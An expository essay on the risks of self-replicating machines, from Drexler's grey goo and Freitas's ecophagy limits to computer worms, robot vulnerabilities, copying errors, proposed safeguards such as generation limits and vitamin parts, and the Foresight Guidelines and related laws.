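Makers that can copy themselves without a producer's help could go on multiplying after everyone has stopped wanting more of them. In a 1972 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would grow, together with its offspring, into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He warned that, used unwisely, it offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Dyson assumed that people would always control the machines' programs, so the disaster he had in mind would come from bad orders. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories go on stripping the planet of minerals after a war because nobody can tell them it has ended.

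The best-known version of this fear comes from *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book about machines that build things atom by atom. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People call this danger "grey goo". The machines need not be grey or gooey, but Drexler's point was that something able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than a weed.

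He illustrated the growth with an imaginary replicator that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. At that rate there would be more than 68 billion replicators after ten hours, and they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the chemicals would run out long before then. The danger therefore depends as much on what the machines can use to make copies as on how fast they multiply.

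### Machines that consume living things

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast grey goo could spread. Its replicator has about 70 million atoms, weighs as much as the smallest living cells, and is made largely of carbon in a diamond-like form. Living things would supply it with both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock contains little of either.

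He calculated several limits separately:

| What limits the machines | Time to consume all life on Earth |
|---|---|
| Copying speed, at 100 seconds a copy | About 2 hours |
| Spreading on the wind from one place | About a month |
| Spreading on the wind from 10,000 evenly spaced places | About 6 hours |
| Heat, if the Earth warms by no more than 4°C | About 20 months |

The first figure is for machines that are already wherever they need to be and have enough of every element. Existing designs for molecular machines call for 19 to 41 times as much sulphur as living matter contains, so waiting for sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

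Heat is the strictest limit. Building a kilogram of such machines would give off about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. Faster machines would heat their surroundings more, and if their last doubling took less than about 12 days, they would boil the water in the plants and animals they were feeding on. Machines slow enough to stay cool would give people more time to respond. New growth might also replace what they consumed if they stayed below a yearly threshold, which lies somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter.

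The figure of 20 months is probably too long. Freitas applies the 100 megajoules to all 5 trillion tonnes of living matter, although he estimates that only the carbon, about 23 per cent of it, could end up in machines. Counting only the mass of the machines would reduce the figure to between four and five months, still far longer than the two hours that copying speed alone would allow.

Freitas concluded that people could detect every kind of attack he examined early enough to stop it. His conclusion is least convincing for what he calls "grey dust", machines that float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. If they were already spread around the world, they would go from covering 1 per cent of the sky, when instruments would detect them, to covering all of it in only three and a half hours. Freitas proposes a fleet of tiny robots that would sweep the air with nets,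 but nobody knows how to build those either, and they would have to be ready in advance.

He thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one would take long, deliberate effort. Drexler came to a similar view. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, argues that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A desktop-sized factory could hold its machines in fixed positions and pass parts between them on conveyors. It could make products, including parts for another factory, without being able to move around, find its own raw materials or mutate.

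Phoenix and Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible and wanted them banned. But they thought builders would have little reason to make one, since weapons that don't replicate would be easier to build and would attract more money. They considered deliberate misuse and an arms race to be larger risks. Drexler's *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition.

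This is a good argument about people who want goods or military power, but it is weaker for someone who wants destruction for its own sake or a researcher who sets out to create artificial life. Freitas named artificial life research as one way such a machine might come about.

### What applies to robots made of metal

Most of Freitas's figures do not apply to robots made of metal. Such robots need steel, copper and silicon, and a forest contains almost none of these. They would take weeks or years to copy themselves instead of minutes, and people could see them.

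The closest of Freitas's cases is "grey lichen", tiny machines that live on bare rock and are made of common elements such as silicon, aluminium and iron. They would have to run on sunlight, because rock provides so little energy. Even if they covered all the land on Earth and captured 30 per cent of the visible light for eight hours a day, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things. Larger metal machines that ran on sunlight would face the same energy limit, but would almost certainly run out of parts first.

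People would also have much longer to react. Any population that doubles at a steady rate grows from 1 per cent of its final size to 100 per cent in between six and seven doublings. That takes three and a half hours for grey dust, but more than six years for makers that double once a year.

Phoenix and Drexler's argument also applies to metal. A factory that copies itself inside a building, from materials people deliver, can produce whatever its owners want without having to forage. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication "a poor criterion to use to judge risk". That seems right, because such a factory can build copies that build more copies and still be unable to survive outdoors.

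The laboratory robots described earlier are in the same position. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Hod Lipson says that runaway replication is not an issue for the robots at MIT because people have to make their parts. He thinks that robots which could make their own parts would have to learn human values, perhaps from examples of good behaviour. But a replicator without AI cannot learn from examples, so its designer would have to build every restraint into the machine or its program.

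### Why bacteria spread and robots do not

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can build everything in its body from sugar, water and a few simple salts, and in good conditions it doubles in about 20 minutes. It can spread without intelligence because these ingredients are common and the same everywhere. Freitas estimates that Earth has about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria, and thinks they may make up nearly half the mass of all life.

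Even so, no single kind of bacterium has taken over the world. The ones that multiply fastest can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. Most bacteria that land somewhere new find nothing they can use, but like seeds, they take so little to make that their species can survive the losses.

Motors and microchips do not occur in nature. Cities contain plenty of both, but in far more designs than a fixed program could cover. A robot programmed to remove the wiper motor from one model of car, for example, could collect motors only where people parked that model, and only until the owners noticed. The supply would also run out unless people kept making the cars.

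Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that feed on a single uniform, energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. He estimated that the world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and traffic would spread the machines along them. Only molecular machines could live this way, since a metal robot might burn a tyre as fuel but could not build itself out of one. Still, the example shows that a replicator needs very little intelligence if its surroundings are uniform.

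### Worms in computers and robots

Computers of the same type provide similar surroundings for a program because they all run the same commands and have the same weaknesses.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread through the early internet by guessing passwords and using flaws in common software. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected, although both numbers were guesses. It attacked only two families of computer. It contained no instructions to destroy anything, but it copied itself so often that many of the computers became too slow to use.

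The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected some administrators to protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate caused the damage, because he had underestimated how often the copies would check. A person watching the worm could have seen the mistake within hours, but the worm had no way to detect it. A friend of Morris's sent out instructions for stopping it that night, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Administrators had to disconnect their computers and remove the worm themselves, which took days.

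Later worms were simpler and faster. In January 2003, Slammer, a worm of only 376 bytes, infected about 75,000 computers. The number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes, too quickly for anyone to stop it by hand.

These worms met all four conditions for a self-replicating threat, and none of them used AI. Their offspring could make offspring, their surroundings supplied everything they needed, there were so many copies that losing some did not matter, and they spread faster than people could respond. But like a self-copying AI, they could spread only to computers that people had already built.

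A worm could spread between robots in the same way. In September 2025, security researchers reported a flaw in the wireless connection of several robot models from the Chinese company Unitree, including four-legged robots and humanoids. The flaw could give an intruder full control of a robot. The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others within range without human help, but they did not report an outbreak.

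An infected robot could do things an infected computer cannot, such as walk into someone or block a door. The worm would not build any robots, and it would lose each one it infected when the battery ran down, unless the robot could recharge itself. Such a worm is still the most realistic way today for robots without AI to become part of a self-replicating threat, because factories have already built thousands of robots with the same design.

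### Could machines evolve beyond their design?

A replicator might also become dangerous through copying mistakes. The mistake would have to be in the plan, so that the offspring inherited it. The offspring would still have to work, and the mistake would have to help them leave more copies than their relatives, for example by letting them use a new material or keep copying after a signal to stop. Large changes would take many generations, because each useful mistake would have to spread before the next could build on it.

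Most manufacturing faults are not inherited. A badly cut gear may ruin one machine, but the plan still describes a good gear. The NASA team's method of pressing sample parts into plaster to make moulds is a possible exception. Aluminium shrinks by more than 1 per cent as it cools, so if each generation cast its samples from the previous generation's, the parts would be about a fifth smaller after 20 generations. Long before then, they would stop fitting parts made in other ways, so the error would end the line of machines rather than improve it.

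Most errors in the plan would stop the offspring from reproducing, as they would in von Neumann's scheme. Machines are especially fragile because their plans usually specify each part directly. If an error makes one gear larger, the gears around it stay the same size and the gearbox jams. A genome instead describes a process of growth, which can adjust, so if a mutation gives an animal longer legs, its muscles, skin and blood vessels grow to match.

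Ellery and Eiben suggest in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* that designers might be able to make a replicator that cannot evolve because every possible error stops it from reproducing. This can already happen in Avida, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Evolution* that earlier self-copying machines, such as the Cornell cubes, could not evolve either, because all their copies were identical.

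Designers can also prevent nearly all errors in the plan. Ellery and Eiben write that space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion. At that rate, a plan for a factory like NASA's, at 272 billion bits, would pick up about 272 errors each time a maker copied it. The maker could reduce this by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote on every bit. If the chance of an error in one copy is p, the chance that at least two copies are wrong at the same place is about 3p², or 3 in 10¹⁸. On average, a maker could then copy the whole plan more than a million times before the vote produced one wrong bit. This assumes that errors occur independently in the three copies, which would not be true if the fault were in the copier.

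Most copying errors break things, so they are more likely to remove a restraint from a machine than to give it a new ability. An error that broke only the safeguard would leave a working replicator that no longer stopped when it should, and it would soon have more descendants than the replicators whose safeguards still worked. Cancer begins in a similar way, when mutations disable enough of the mechanisms that limit how often healthy cells divide.

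Some researchers want robots to evolve because evolution can produce designs that suit places engineers don't understand well. Eiben and colleagues warn that the adaptability and randomness of such systems "severely weaken human control". Ellery and Eiben doubt that people could fully steer the evolution of self-replicating machines, and consider partial control more dangerous than no control because it gives an illusion of control.

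### Designs that are meant to stop

Many of the proposed safeguards appear in the Foresight Guidelines, which members of the Foresight Institute and others completed in 2000 as a code for developers of molecular machines. Most of these safeguards would also work for larger machines.

As an example of a broadcast architecture, Freitas and Merkle describe a design in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, so that their number doubles until the surfaces are full. The arms get their parts, power and commands from outside, and stop if any of these is cut off. A broken receiver or a lost signal therefore also halts them. The safeguard fails if someone else learns to send the commands, or if anyone adds a memory that can record and replay them. Broadcasting works best when all the machines are doing the same thing in the same conditions, so it suits a factory much better than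 a scrapyard.

Designers can also make a replicator depend on a vitamin part or a special fuel. Ellery and Eiben propose two such controls for their planned machines on the Moon. The machines would get salt from Earth, because the Moon has little sodium or chlorine, and would get tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a centre near the lunar south pole. Without the salt, they could not make certain magnets, clear glass or the chemicals they need to extract metals.

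Whether withholding salt works depends on the place. Ellery and Eiben recognise that it would not work on Mars, and it would be useless beside the sea on Earth, where microchips would be better to withhold. Machines with a stockpile could keep replicating until they had used it up, and withholding a part prevents new copies without stopping the machines that already exist. A growing population of machines would also put pressure on suppliers to make deliveries easier, which would weaken the control.

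Encryption is meant to prevent both evolution and theft. Under the Guidelines, a replicator that carries its own plan should encrypt it so that any copying error turns the whole plan into nonsense. A mutated machine then could not reproduce. With some encryption methods, however, one wrong bit in the encrypted plan produces only one wrong bit in the decoded plan. The machine also has to decode the plan to use it, so an error can occur after decoding, and a thief who takes the machine apart may find the key. Encryption also doesn't stop a replicator from making perfect copies.

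*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes another safeguard, a limit on the number of generations. It is modelled on human cells, most of which can divide only 40 to 60 times. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* explains that each machine's building plan would begin with a row of blank memory cells. The copier would always skip the first cell, so each generation's plan would be one cell shorter. When the blank cells ran out, the next copy would lose part of the real plan.

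A limit on generations can still allow millions of machines. As Universe Today describes the process, only the copy becomes shorter, so the parent can go on producing offspring until it wears out. Suppose a designer allows ten generations after the first machine, every machine that can still reproduce completes one copy per cycle, and none wears out. After 30 cycles there would be about 53 million machines, compared with about 1.07 billion if there were no limit. To keep the total small, the designer must also limit the number of copies each machine can make. If each could make only two, the population would stop at 2,047.

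With an audit trail, each machine would keep a record of which machine built it and when. Inspectors could use these records to count the copies, find any missing ones and trace them to whoever built the first machine. This would help a careful owner notice a problem early and help a court decide who was responsible. But audit trails do not stop anything directly. Somebody has to read the records, and a machine whose record-keeping has failed may keep building.

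The strictest proposal is to build all robots in one place. In Eiben's EvoSphere, robots that perform well can combine their designs to produce new ones, but only a central "birth clinic" can build the bodies. New robots train in a nursery before they start work. If the operators shut down the clinic, no more robots are built, although the existing ones continue. This is mass production rather than self-replication, because none of the robots can build another by itself. Its main safety advantage is that it prevents exponential growth. Ellery and Eiben reject it as impractical for the Moon for the same reason, since exponential growth is what makes replicators attractive.

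Ellery and Eiben recommend using several safeguards at once, and compare them to the layers of air defence around a navy ship. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and fail independently, all three should fail together only once in a billion times. But a single programming mistake, or an owner who finds the limits inconvenient, could disable them all.

### Guidelines and laws

The first development principle in the Foresight Guidelines is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines also call for developers to discourage evolution, limit the spread of replicators and make them traceable.

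The Guidelines rely on self-regulation rather than law, and are modelled loosely on the rules that American biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Companies that followed them might get cheaper insurance, and those that refused would "if possible" find it harder to get patents, technology and access to markets. In June 2000, Zyvex, a nanotechnology company where both Freitas and Merkle worked, became the first company to support them. Its president wanted funding agencies to require grant applicants to pledge adherence.

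In 2003, according to Freitas and Merkle, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating machines and their release into nature needed standards or guidelines. The final law included only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society judged self-replicating machines too distant a prospect to concern regulators.

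Freitas had gone further in 2000, calling for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, with exceptions for software simulations and for biology, which already had its own rules. Freitas and Merkle later wrote that countries should outlaw any replicator that was not "inherently safe", that is, any that could evolve or compete with living things for resources.

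Binding laws already cover other replicators. In the European Union, nobody may release a genetically modified organism without official consent. Robert Morris, who released a self-copying computer program in 1988, was convicted under an American computer crime law and received three years' probation, a fine of $10,050 and 400 hours of community service. Robots that build other robots would also be subject to laws that don't mention replication. European rules require most machinery to have an emergency stop, and the owner of a robot that dismantled other people's cars would be liable for the damage. But an emergency stop on each machine is of little use if there are a million of them, and liability matters only if someone can find the owner and the owner can pay.

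### A builder who ignores the rules

A builder who wanted a runaway replicator could leave out the expiry date, the encryption and the audit trail, and the machine would be easier to build without them. The other safeguards are harder to remove. A machine that doesn't rely on broadcast commands must carry its own plan and deal with its own faults, and one that doesn't rely on vitamin parts must make its own chips and motors. Nobody has managed either outside the simplest laboratory settings. For now, this difficulty protects against a malicious builder more than any guideline does.

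Freitas and Merkle argue against trying to stop research on molecular machines, because the attempt would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups working on defences. They think effective countermeasures are feasible but would take a lot of effort. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that defensive shields against such technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. His objection is strongest against defences that replicate, which is why Freitas preferred ones that don't.

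Freitas and Merkle also expect defences against harmful machines to be as good as those people have developed against harmful living things. They argue that people have lived with natural replicators for thousands of years and have managed the risks. That record is less comforting than they suggest, because smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it.

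Metal robots would be much easier to fight than germs. Freitas gives a rule for how many defenders are needed to keep the number of replicators from growing. It depends on how long a defender takes to find and disable one replicator and how long a replicator takes to copy itself. If a crew can disable one replicator a day and each replicator builds one copy a year, one crew can keep 365 replicators from increasing, and a second crew would start to reduce their number. If the replicators copied themselves every five weeks, as Feynman hoped his would, each crew could hold back only 35.
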